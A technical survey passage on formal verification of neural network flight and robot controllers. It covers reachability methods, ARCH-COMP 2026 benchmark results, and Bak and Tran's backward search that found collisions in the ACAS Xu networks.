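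*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) computes sets of this kind from recorded data. Its guarantee applies to the distribution of that data, which depends on both the starting states and the controller used during recording. Retraining the network changes the distribution of trajectories, so the original guarantee no longer applies directly. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a learned model to predict the motion of a plant whose equations are unknown. Its safety probability accounts for errors in that model and for the limited number of samples, but it also applies to starting states drawn from a particular distribution.

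Changing that distribution can greatly change the collision rate. In Sheikhi and Bak's simulations, collisions were over 700 times as common when the geometry was fixed and only the speeds varied as when all the starting values varied. A bound for the wider distribution would be almost useless for estimating the risk to an aircraft that often meets traffic in that one geometry.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) note in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that data from feedback control often violate conformal prediction's assumption that recorded and new trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Adaptive versions of conformal prediction relax this assumption but guarantee coverage only as a long-run average. Nath and colleagues also note that the number of samples needed to estimate reachable sets from simulations grows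 rapidly with the horizon.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) assumes less about the distribution, requiring only the mean and covariance of the current state. The method bounds the average violation in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases for every distribution with that mean and covariance. This makes the test much stricter. If the quantity of concern is a single number and $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the safety limit must be at least 3 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 1.75 if the distribution is known to be normal. Kishida applies the method to only one step of a control loop with a linear plant, whereas the encounter that Bak and Tran found ended in a collision after 62 steps.

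## Forward reachability from a set of starting states

Forward reachability works out where the system could be after each control period if it may start anywhere in the initial set. It covers every start, including those that random simulation would almost never draw, and its guarantee doesn't depend on how likely each start is. The method encloses the reachable set in a simple shape, such as a box that gives a range for each state variable, and repeats four steps:

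1. Bound the network's output over every state in the box.
2. Bound the plant's motion from those states, under those outputs, for one control period.
3. Check whether the plant could enter the unsafe set during that period.
4. If it could not, enclose the states possible at the end of the period in a new box and start again.

If this continues to the horizon without touching the unsafe set, the property holds for every start.

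In one such box from the ACAS Xu model of Clavière and colleagues, the intruder is 8,000 to 8,500 feet ahead of the ownship and up to 20 feet to the left, flying almost straight at it. The program converts the positions into the distances and angles that the network takes as input, then bounds the network's five scores, one for each advisory. Suppose clear of conflict scores between 0.2 and 0.5, weak left between 0.1 and 0.3, and the other three advisories always above 0.6. The controller chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so it may choose clear of conflict or weak left somewhere in the box, but never the other three.

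Clavière and colleagues model the aircraft's motion with validated simulation, a numerical method that includes a bound on its error in every result. For each second of flight, it produces a box containing every state the aircraft could reach during that second, which they test for collisions, and a smaller box for the end of the second, where the next step begins. They divide each second into ten shorter steps because a single box around the full second would consist mostly of states the aircraft can't reach. Since the test covers the whole second, it can't miss an intruder that enters and leaves the collision zone within that time.

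If the enclosure touches the unsafe set, the tool can simulate individual starting states to look for a real counterexample, or try again with a tighter enclosure. If neither settles the question, it returns "unknown". Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, stress that this result does not imply that the system is unsafe. It doesn't suggest that the system is probably safe either. The enclosure may be too loose, the search may have missed a real violation, or the program may have run out of memory.

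### How the error grows

A very simple loop is enough to make the enclosure useless within a few steps. Let the state be a single number $x$ that starts between −1 and 1, with

$$x' = x + u, \qquad u = -0.5x.$$

The controller halves $x$ at every step, so after five steps $x$ is within about 0.03 of zero. Suppose a tool bounds $u$ separately from $x$. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $u$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool computes that $x + u$ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. Each further step multiplies the radius of this interval by 1.5.

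| Step | True radius | Computed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.59 |

Both bounds in the first step are correct, and the bound on $u$ is exact. The error comes from combining them. The tool allows for $x = 1$ together with $u = 0.5$, but the controller gives that output only when $x = -1$. Combining the bounds this way ignores the fact that the controller always pushes against the deviation, which makes a stabilising controller look destabilising. If the unsafe set began at 2, the tool would fail to prove safety at the second step.

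The tool has to carry information about how $u$ depends on $x$ into the next step. Even a perfect verifier for the network alone would not help here, because the bound on $u$ is already as tight as possible.

### Keeping the dependence on the state

Linear bounds are the simplest way to do this. Suppose that the controller is a network whose output is close to $-0.5x$, and a verifier shows that

$$-0.5x - 0.05 \;\le\; u \;\le\; -0.5x + 0.05.$$

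Adding $x$ to all three parts puts the next state within 0.05 of $0.5x$. The radius then shrinks from 1 to 0.55, 0.325, 0.213, 0.156 and 0.128. The final radius is four times the true radius of the original loop, but 59 times smaller than 7.59.

Other methods keep more of the dependence. A *Taylor model* writes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval for the remaining error. A *polynomial zonotope* writes every coordinate as a polynomial in shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, $x$ would be $a$ and $u$ would be $-0.5a$, so their sum would be exactly $0.5a$. Polynomials can also describe curved sets, which boxes and straight lines enclose badly.

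The four tools in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition combine these ideas differently. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and the plant. CROWN-Reach computes linear bounds on the network and inserts them into Taylor models of the plant. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant, but zonotopes for the network. The fourth tool, immrax, combines linear bounds on the network with a linear approximation of the motion around a central trajectory. According to Akinwande and colleagues, using one representation for both the network and the plant makes it easier to reason about them together, while using separate ones works better for large networks.

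The bounds also get looser as the set gets larger, because a straight line fits a curved function less well over a wider range. Suppose that the error in the scalar loop is $0.3r^2$ for a set of radius $r$, so that the next radius is

$$r' = 0.5r + 0.3r^2.$$

A set of radius 1.5 shrinks to 1.43, then 1.32, then 1.19, but a set of radius 2 grows to 2.2, then 2.55, then 3.23. The same tool on the same system would therefore prove a tight bound for the smaller set and return "unknown" for the larger one.

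Boxes also become too large when the set rotates, a problem known as the *wrapping effect*. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such turns the square is back where it started, but a tool that draws a new box after each turn ends up with one 16 times as wide. Aircraft are affected because the intruder's position is measured relative to the ownship's nose. Each second of a strong turn rotates the set by 3 degrees, which makes a square box about 5% wider. After 20 seconds, the box is 2.7 times as wide from this effect alone.

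### Splitting the initial set

A tool can also cut the initial set into pieces and follow each one. In the example where the tool bounds $u$ separately, ten equal pieces reduce the five-step radius from 7.59 to 0.79, and 100 pieces reduce it to 0.11. But the error still grows by 50% at every step. After ten steps, the 100 pieces give a radius of 0.58, while the true radius is 0.001.

Julian and Kochenderfer in effect split the boxes again at every one-second step, replacing each enlarged box with all the cells of their fixed grid that it touches. With 100 cells between −1 and 1, this would reduce the ten-step radius in the scalar example to about 0.06. Rounding outwards to whole cells adds some error at each step, but the controller shrinks the old error faster than the rounding adds to it. The drawback is that the grid has to cover everywhere the system might go.

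The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Ten pieces per dimension make 10,000 in four dimensions and a trillion in twelve, so tools try to split only where it helps. One ARCH-COMP problem has a quadrotor with six uncertain starting values. CROWN-Reach splits each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one of the velocity ranges into two, which makes 1,024 pieces. Splitting all six ranges into eight would make 262,144. The pieces are independent, so a computer can process many of them in parallel.

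Sometimes a single box can't work as the starting set. For example, Clavière and colleagues start the intruder anywhere on a circle around the ownship. Any box that contains the whole circle also contains its centre, where the aircraft have already collided.

### When a set straddles two advisories

The ACAS Xu controller picks one of five advisories, so a small change in the state can switch the command from straight flight to a turn. If a box of states crosses the boundary between two advisories, no single command applies to the whole box.

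Clavière and colleagues copy the box once for each advisory the network might choose, and follow every copy. Each copy uses a different network in the next step, because the previous advisory selects the network. With five advisories and 20 steps, a single starting box could lead to $5^{20}$ copies, or about 95 trillion. To prevent this, they repeatedly merge the two closest boxes with the same advisory until the number of boxes reaches a set limit. Their experiment used a limit of five, the smallest that works for five advisories, because boxes with different advisories can't be merged.

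Merging adds states that the aircraft can't reach. If one box has the intruder 100 to 200 feet to the left and another has it 400 to 500 feet to the left, the merged box covers everything from 100 to 500 feet. Copying also adds unreachable states, because each copy keeps the whole box, including the part where the network's output would have been different.

The alternative is to cut the set along the boundary. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, do this with *star sets*, which have the form

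$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; A\alpha \le d \,\}$$

where $c$ is a centre, the $v_i$ are directions, and the constraints $A\alpha \le d$ limit how far the set extends. While every ReLU stays in one state, the scores are linear functions of the input. The condition that weak left scores lower than clear of conflict is then just one more linear constraint, and the set stays a star. Each piece gets only the advisory that the network would really give it. The number of pieces could still explode, but every cut makes them smaller, so they are less likely to straddle another boundary later.

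In some problems, branching never arises. On the VerticalCAS benchmark, CROWN-Reach checks at each step that the whole set gets the same advisory.

### Three studies of aircraft encounters

Three studies have applied forward reachability to networks that give turn advisories. Their initial sets are very different.

| | Julian and Kochenderfer | Clavière and colleagues | Manzanas Lopez and colleagues |
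|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | HorizontalCAS (40) | ACAS Xu, equal altitude (5) | ACAS Xu, equal altitude (5) |
| Starting geometry | any position and heading in sensor range, 80 s before loss of vertical separation | anywhere on an 8,000 ft circle, any inward heading | ten encounters with small changes in the ownship's position |
| Speeds (ft/s), ownship and intruder | 200 and 185 | 700 and 600 | one fixed pair per encounter |
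| Time between advisories | 1 s | 1 s | 2 s |
| Result | proven for exact turn rates | proven for 90.3% of starts | proven for all ten |

None of them lets the speeds vary, although the full ACAS Xu problem includes every speed in the networks' range.

Julian and Kochenderfer's initial set covers the widest range of geometries. Their grid has 74.1 million cells, from about 206,000 positions with 360 headings each. They used ReluVal, a program that bounds network outputs, to find which of the five advisories each of the 40 networks could give in each cell. This took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. They trained the networks to take the intruder's position as $x$ and $y$ coordinates because bounds on distance and angle would have been much looser. At every step, they added intruders at the edge of sensor range to allow for aircraft that arrive later but closer in altitude.

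For an intruder that flies perfectly straight and an ownship that turns at exactly the advised rate, they proved a separation of at least 1,046 feet. Clavière and colleagues object that the method checks only whole seconds. This is harmless at these speeds. The aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s and are never more than half a second from a check, so if they are at least 1,046 feet apart at every check, they are at least 850 feet apart in between.

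The restriction to exact turn rates matters more. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the turn rates vary slightly, the enlarged set reached the collision zone. They then trained new networks with a lower penalty for alerts, which made the system warn earlier and more often. The new networks passed when every turn rate, including the intruder's, could vary by 0.2 degrees per second. That is much less variation than in the model used to design the advice, where the intruder can turn at up to 1 degree per second.

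VerticalCAS shows the same effect more gradually. For an intruder in level flight, Julian and Kochenderfer widened the range of accelerations the pilot may use after each advisory. The table gives the smallest separation they could prove when the aircraft meet horizontally.

| Acceleration range widened by (ft/s²) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven vertical separation (ft) | 390 | 375 | 215 | 200 | 113 | 101 | 12 |

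At 6 ft/s² the separation falls below the required 100 feet and the proof fails, possibly only because of the over-approximation.

Julian and Kochenderfer also tested how close an intruder can start. They proved safety for HorizontalCAS when the initial set left out a circle reaching 11,600 feet ahead of the ownship and 2,000 feet behind it. The proof failed with a smaller circle that reached only 10,000 feet ahead. It also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because the over-approximation let the intruder close in faster than a real one could. Adding a range of speeds, with ten bands for each aircraft, would make 7.4 billion cells and take a single processor about two and a half years at the same rate.

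Clavière and colleagues divided their circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting boxes. If the proof failed for a box, they cut it into eight, then did the same to any unresolved pieces. The analysis took about 12 days on a 24-core computer and proved 90.3% of the starts safe. The proven share was only about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, compared with 85 to 100% elsewhere. These percentages are shares of the initial set, not probabilities of safe flight.

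At least some of the remaining 9.7% are real near mid-air collisions. Suppose the intruder starts 8,000 feet dead ahead and flies straight at the ownship. In this model the first advisory takes effect after one second, so the ownship flies straight until then. Even if it makes a strong turn from then on, the aircraft pass about 485 feet apart, just inside the 500-foot limit, so no controller with these turn rates could have reached 100%.

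Clavière and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such a partial proof to check whether an encounter starts in a proven box and, if it doesn't, switch to a more robust controller.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proved every case they tried, but from much smaller initial sets. Their ten encounters include head-on approaches, tail chases and intruders closing from either side, mostly from a distance of 43,736 feet. Using a tool called NNV, they could vary the ownship's starting position by 100 feet in each direction. To save computation, they added this uncertainty at a later point in each encounter instead of at its start. When the intruder chased the ownship from behind, NNV ran out of memory, so they varied the position in only one direction. With nnenum, which splits sets exactly along the advisory boundaries, they could vary the position by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 feet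 in the other, an area 100 times as large as the 100-by-100-foot one used with NNV.

These proofs are compatible with the collisions that Bak and Tran sampled. Most of those collisions involved a slow ownship and a very fast intruder, but in the ten encounters, the intruder flies at 600 ft/s or less whenever the ownship flies below 210 ft/s.

### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP allows a wider comparison because all the tools run on the same problems and hardware. The 2026 competition reused the 12 benchmarks from 2025, and Sasaki and colleagues describe the verdicts as essentially unchanged. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote part of its code, which cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

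The networks are small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Open-loop verifiers handle networks with millions of parameters, but in a closed loop the errors from the network and the plant feed into each other at every step. The table gives each proof's time in seconds on some of the harder problems. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
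|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 | 135 | not proven | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |

We can infer little about a system from an "unknown" result. For the double pendulum, CORA could not settle the property, but CROWN-Reach proved it after splitting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach proved it with 72.

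The quadrotor has 12 state variables. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start between −0.4 and 0.4, while its angles and rotation rates start at zero. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that it settles at the required altitude from anywhere in this set. JuliaReach proved this only for starting values between −0.004 and 0.004, which took about ten seconds. That range is 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, so covering the full set would take a trillion pieces of that size. Checking them one at a time on the same machine would take roughly 300,000 years.

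No tool has solved the spacecraft docking problem, although it has only four state variables. A small spacecraft approaches another one, and for 40 seconds its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

$$\text{speed} \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.002054 \times \text{distance}.$$

Simulations suggest that the controller obeys the limit. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of proving this to the nonlinear condition, the only one of its kind in the competition. The initial set probably contributes too. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 units away and moves at 0.396, while the limit there is 0.403. The margin is less than 2% before the controller acts, so even a small over-approximation will exceed the limit. JuliaReach proved the property when the starting velocities were halved, which leaves a wide margin.

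CartPole, in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole, is hard to verify mainly because it has many control steps. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the property covers the first ten seconds, or 500 steps. Between 8 and 10 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and rotation rate must all be within 0.001 of zero. CORA is the only tool with a proof, and its developers had to shrink the initial set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which left less than 3% of its volume.

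Disproving a property is often quicker than proving one. On a simple model of an airplane, three tools found a violation in under seven seconds. JuliaReach started from the highest starting value in every dimension and found a violation within seven control periods. Ordinary simulations have rounding errors, so CORA and JuliaReach also enclose the violating run in a reachable set. They count the run as a counterexample only if the whole enclosure violates the property.

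As in the single pendulum problem, immrax's verdicts apply to a network that updates continuously. The competition report is also inconsistent about the verdict for a rotating rigid body. Its table marks the property as false, but the text describes it as verified by immrax.

### Training a controller to be verifiable

The navigation problem, in which a robot drives around an obstacle to a goal, tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. It compares a standard controller with a robust one, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The standard controller learned by trial and error from individual states. Training for the robust controller represented each uncertain state as a set and adjusted the network based on its outputs over the whole set.

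CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one. CROWN-Reach needed 25 pieces for the robust controller and 640 for the standard one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. A likely reason is that this kind of training discourages outputs that vary widely across a small region, which tightens the bounds on the network and slows the growth of the enclosure.

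A controller can be easy to verify and still perform badly. A network that always advised straight flight would be trivial to bound but would not avoid any collisions. The double pendulum has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the property of the less robust one, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations of the more robust one's property. However, the more robust controller has to keep the pendulum within tighter limits, but for a shorter time.

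### Branch-and-bound over the whole loop

CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande and colleagues, applies the linear bounds and branch-and-bound of open-loop verifiers to the closed loop. It combines all the control steps into one large calculation, with a copy of the network and the equations of motion for each step. It can then compute linear bounds backward from the final state to the starting state, which preserves the dependencies between states at different times.

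Open-loop verifiers have ready-made linear bounds for ReLUs and similar functions, but not for equations of motion in which several variables interact, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER encloses each of these functions between two flat surfaces, whose slopes it can adjust to tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it can split the problem by the state of a neuron or by the starting state, as open-loop verifiers do, or by a state partway through the trajectory. For example, it might analyze the trajectories in which a car's heading at step 15 is above some value separately from those in which it is below.

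Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 problem instances from ARCH-COMP 2025, compared with eight for CORA, the next best. But four of the 12 properties are false, and for those a tool counted as successful if it computed a reachable set. On the other eight, the difference is smaller:

| Tool | Proofs, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 |
| CORA | 5 |
| immrax | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 3 |
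| OVERTVerify | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 |

CLIPPER's closest predecessors are OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, which translate the whole loop into an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables. CLIPPER was at least 3.5 times as fast on every instance they support. On a simple car model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, OvertPoly took over an hour and OVERTVerify took four and a half hours, but CORA took only 13 seconds. CLIPPER did not solve the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking problem.

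These figures can't be compared directly with the competition's own because Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps and modified CROWN-Reach and immrax to work with them. In this version, neither CORA nor CROWN-Reach could verify the quadrotor, although both do so in the competition. Another benchmark is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. All four competition tools prove that it reaches its goal under two of its controllers, but in the discrete version the property is false for both.

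CLIPPER reports its reachable sets as axis-aligned boxes, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the car and navigation problems, where the set rotates as the vehicle turns. Splitting on intermediate states recovers some of the precision. With 96 pieces in each case, it produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial set, but took 15 to 25% more computing time.

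## Searching backward from a collision

A forward analysis has to cover every state in which an encounter may begin. For ACAS Xu, the intruder starts in a 2,400-foot-wide ring with about 1,200 times the area of the 500-foot circle that counts as a near mid-air collision. Bak and Tran therefore start from the circle and work backward in one-second steps through the states that could have led to a collision. If no chain of these states connects a collision to a permitted start, the system is safe.

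Suppose a robot drives along a line towards a wall. At each step, a network outputs a command to move one metre forward or one metre back. The robot starts three to four metres from the wall and must never be less than one metre away. It can enter the unsafe metre only by moving forward from between one and two metres away. If the network outputs "back" throughout that stretch, no collision is possible, and its outputs elsewhere don't need to be checked. If it outputs "forward" at some points there, the search moves on to the states one metre further out. The search continues until it runs out of earlier states or reaches a permitted start.

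Searching backward is hard because it requires finding all the states in which a network gives a particular output, whereas running the network on one input is easy. Bak and Tran avoid this problem by rounding.

### Rounding the state

*State quantization* means rounding the state to a grid before passing it to the network. On Bak and Tran's coarsest grid, the cells are 500 feet wide in position, 100 ft/s in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. If the intruder is 8,120 feet ahead, the network receives 8,250 feet, the centre of the cell from 8,000 to 8,500. The rounding affects only the network's input, so the aircraft still move continuously.

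The network now has finitely many possible inputs, so running it once gives its advice for a whole cell. This works for a network of any size or design. A grid over the system's full range would have about 1.5 billion cells for each of the 45 networks, but the backward search runs a network only on cells that could lead to a collision.

Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and heading instead of the distance and angles that the network takes as input, because the motion is simpler in those coordinates. They describe each aircraft by two position coordinates and two velocity components. While the ownship turns at a constant rate $c$, these eight numbers follow a linear equation with a matrix $A_c$, so the state one second earlier is

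$$s_{k-1} = e^{-A_c}\, s_k.$$

This formula turns a flat-sided set of states into another flat-sided set without over-approximation. The set is enlarged only at the beginning, when straight edges replace the curved boundary of each range of velocities. At 1,200 ft/s, this adds about 0.1 ft/s.

### From a collision to a start

The advice depends only on the relative positions and headings of the aircraft, so Bak and Tran can always place the intruder at the origin, flying due east, at the moment of collision. They then divide the unsafe set into cells.

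| Quantity | Division | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship's position | 500-foot squares covering the circle | 4 |
| Ownship's speed | 100 to 1,200 ft/s, in bands of 100 | 11 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s, in bands of 100 | 12 |
| Ownship's heading | 360 degrees, in steps of 1.5 | 240 |
| Last advisory | any of the five | 5 |
| Vertical time | zero throughout, or falling by one each second | 2 |

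The product is 1,267,200 cells. The program examines each one separately:

1. Move the cell back one second under its last advisory.
2. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, choose the network that would have been in use, and run it on every rounded state that the moved cell touches.
3. Keep the rounded states for which the network gives the advisory used in step 1.
4. If one of these lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, report an unsafe path. Otherwise, repeat the process from the states that remain.

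If the network gives the right advisory everywhere in the moved cell, the program keeps the cell whole. Otherwise, it splits the cell along the grid lines, which limits the number of pieces.

In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the aircraft ended up 309 feet apart after a strong right turn. A second earlier they were 765 feet apart and the network advised a strong right, so that earlier state is a real predecessor. Fifty-eight seconds before the collision, the intruder was 62,001 feet away and outside the system's range, which makes that state a permitted start.

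An unsafe path of the rounded system may not exist in the original one, because the network can give different advice at the exact state than at the rounded one. Bak and Tran therefore run a simulation without rounding, starting from the middle of the unsafe region. If the aircraft collide, they have a real counterexample. If not, they halve one of the three cell sizes and search again. They can begin the new search with the regions that failed on the coarser grid.

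### What the theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem is that the rounded system is safe if the search finds no unsafe path from any cell. Any collision in the rounded system would end in one of the cells. The state before it would lie in the moved cell, and the network would have given the right advisory there, so the program would have kept it. The same holds at every earlier step, so the program would eventually have reached the start and reported it. In theory, the search could follow a path backward forever without reaching a start, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

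The original system can be unsafe even when the rounded system is safe. Suppose the robot's network outputs "back" only between 1.2 and 2 metres from the wall, and "forward" everywhere else. With one-metre cells, every distance between one and two metres is rounded to 1.5, where the network outputs "back", so the rounded robot never gets too close. But the original robot, starting at 3.1 metres, moves to 2.1, then 1.1, then 0.1.

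Cells a quarter of a metre wide would expose this fault, but the procedure would never use them because it refines the grid only when a proof fails, and here the first proof succeeds.

The completeness theorem guarantees that repeated refinement ends either in a proof for the rounded system or in a collision of the original one. These outcomes concern different controllers, so the method is not complete for the original networks.

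The argument for this theorem is also stronger in some cases than in others. If all the starting states in a small ball lead to a collision through the same advisories, they fill a region of some size in the unsafe set, and a fine enough grid has a cell inside that region. If the collisions come only from isolated starting states, the argument relies on computers storing numbers with finite precision. Refinement must then end eventually, but it may take an impractical amount of work.

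Engineers could round the network's inputs on the aircraft too, so that the proof covers the controller that flies. Bak and Tran suggest this could help with certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. They expect the rounding to make the controller perform slightly worse.

### Collisions in under a minute, and one proof

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety for the full range of speeds. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute, and the original networks also led to collisions from those starting states.

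Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, so they limited the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, less than a fifth of its speed range. With cells of 250 feet and 50 ft/s, this required $16 \times 4 \times 24 \times 240 \times 5 \times 2$, or about 3.7 million, cells. The program proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system is safe at these speeds, for every intruder speed in the operating range and whether or not the vertical separation changes.

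The rounded system was unsafe at ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s. After refining the grid, Bak and Tran found a collision under the original networks when the ownship was flying at 964 ft/s.

They also tried the fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s from Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS study, and proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds. With 128 virtual processors, that is at most about two processor hours, compared with 227 for the forward analysis. However, the forward analysis gave a guarantee for networks without rounding and could also allow for varying turn rates.

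### Four ways to collide

Bak and Tran published four collisions in full, including the tail chase described earlier. The last column of the table is calculated from the starting states of those four collisions.

| Encounter | Ownship and intruder speeds (ft/s) | Steps | Final separation (ft) | Closest approach if neither had turned (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 and 1,113 | 59 | 309 | 493 |
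| Tail chase | 114 and 1,100 | 62 | 254 | 4,257 |
| Fast ownship | 964 and 1,198 | 76 | 498.5 | 4,740 |
| Slow intruder | 111 and 390 | 158 | 471 | 75 |

In the first encounter, the controller advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft still collide. With the ownship at the origin and facing along the x-axis, the intruder starts at (27,812, 55,414) feet and moves at (−533.18, −1,041.60) ft/s relative to it. If neither aircraft had turned, they would have passed at

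$$\frac{|(27{,}812)(-1{,}041.60) - (55{,}414)(-533.18)|}{\sqrt{533.18^2 + 1{,}041.60^2}} \approx 493 \text{ feet}.$$

This is just inside the 500-foot limit, so the encounter would have counted as a collision even without the system. The system failed to prevent the collision and brought the aircraft closer together.

The system's range was already long enough to avoid the collision, though Bak and Tran suggest extending it so that the system can turn the ownship earlier. When the intruder came within range, the ownship was about 6,200 feet from the intruder's track. Holding a weak left turn from then on would have kept the ownship more than 2,700 feet from that track. The weak right turn instead carried it onto the track shortly before the intruder arrived.

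The fast ownship collides only because it turns. The aircraft start 75 seconds before they lose vertical separation. If neither turned, they would pass each other after 39 seconds, while still separated vertically, and would be about 56,000 feet apart horizontally when they lost vertical separation. Instead, the controller advises 63 weak right turns in a row, which turn the ownship until it is flying almost parallel to the intruder, so the two aircraft are still close together when they reach the same altitude.

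The collision was avoidable until quite late, as Bak and Tran suspected from the flight paths. If the ownship had flown straight for the last seven seconds, the two aircraft would have ended about 830 feet apart. The controller advised seven strong right turns instead.

In the last encounter, the aircraft are on course for an almost direct hit, and the controller advises weak left turns from step 56 to step 141. By then the intruder is nearly straight behind the ownship, and the angle to it passes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The intruder has hardly moved relative to the ownship, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other, and in the same step the advice changes from weak left to strong right. The ownship turns back across the intruder's track and is only about 420 feet past that track when the intruder arrives. A continued weak left turn would have kept the aircraft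 about 700 feet apart.

Bak and Tran think the jump in the angle probably caused the collision. The change of advice clearly caused it, but the evidence that the jump caused the change is weaker. The angle also passes 180 degrees in the other three encounters, and the advice stays the same at that point. The network may instead have copied the change from the score table, since the intruder had just moved from one side of the ownship's tail to the other. Looking up the same states in the table would help settle this. Using position coordinates, as HorizontalCAS does, would remove the jump.

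Bak and Tran describe two details of this encounter inconsistently. They call it a 159-second trace but list 158 states. They also label it level flight, but elsewhere use its length to choose the starting vertical times for simulations in which the vertical separation changes.

### How the assumptions affect the results

Bak and Tran's ideal assumptions make the collisions more convincing, because neither noise nor an unpredictable intruder can explain them. The same collisions would also be possible in a more realistic model that allows manoeuvres and errors, as long as it still permits straight flight and perfect measurements.

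However, some of the collisions have little margin. The fast ownship ends up only 1.5 feet inside the limit, so a slightly different turn rate could make that encounter a near miss. Bak and Tran also leave out the designers' final adjustment of the scores, which might change the advice in any of the four encounters.

The same assumptions make the proof weaker. It doesn't cover an intruder that turns, a pilot who responds late, collisions between the once-a-second checks, or sensor noise. Rounding to 250-foot cells shifts each position coordinate by up to 125 feet, but this doesn't allow for measurement error, because the proof assumes that the controller always identifies the right cell. An error of a few feet near a grid line would put the aircraft in the next cell.

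### Since 2022

Bak and Tran presented their results at the NASA Formal Methods symposium in 2022. No independent group seems to have published a replication or disputed the collisions since. Sheikhi and Bak found collisions again in simulations in 2023, but Bak worked on both studies. They also provide code for testing the same networks on a detailed model of an F-16 fighter, though the collision rates they report come from the simpler motion model.

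Other researchers can check the collisions fairly easily, because Bak and Tran released their code and gave the exact starting states. A calculator is enough to check the motion in the published traces, but checking the advice requires running the networks.

Nobody seems to have repaired the networks to prevent these collisions either. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) describes repairs to 34 of them, but only to make them satisfy Property 2, the open-loop rule about slow, distant intruders. The original training data were not available, so the repair used random inputs labelled with the original networks' scores. Training on those labels encourages a network to keep its old advice, including any dangerous turns.

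*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes another approach for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, which is to supplement the network with a table of corrections. Engineers run the network at every point of the original table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system uses the stored advisory if there is one, and otherwise the network's. The best networks matched at least 97% of the original table, so the table of corrections could be fairly small.

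This guarantees that the system agrees with the original table at every grid point, but not that it avoids collisions. If the table's advice leads to a collision, the corrected system will give the same advice. An earlier version used verification tools to check whole regions between grid points, but only at equal altitude and for one pair of speeds.

Sheikhi and Bak warn that rounding may not work for controllers with more inputs than this one, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *CAREER*, Bak's outline of a project that began in August 2023, also restricts the goal to controllers with few inputs. The project includes work on a more compact way to store irregular sets of states, which could reduce the number of pieces the search has to follow.

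### Backward sets without rounding

Bak and Tran's method tries each possible advisory in turn, which depends on there being only five. Many controllers instead output a continuous quantity, such as a force, so there are infinitely many commands to try. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to approximate the earlier states for such controllers without rounding the network's inputs.

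Disturbances make it necessary to distinguish two backward sets. The *may set* contains every state from which at least one permitted disturbance leads to the target. The *must set* contains only the states from which every permitted disturbance leads there. Suppose that the next state is

$$x' = 0.5x + d, \qquad -0.1 \le d \le 0.1,$$

and the target is the range from 1 to 2. The may set runs from 1.8 to 4.2, and the must set from 2.2 to 3.8. If the target is unsafe, a start at 2 is dangerous because some disturbances lead into it. If the target is a goal, a start at 2 is not good enough because some disturbances miss it.

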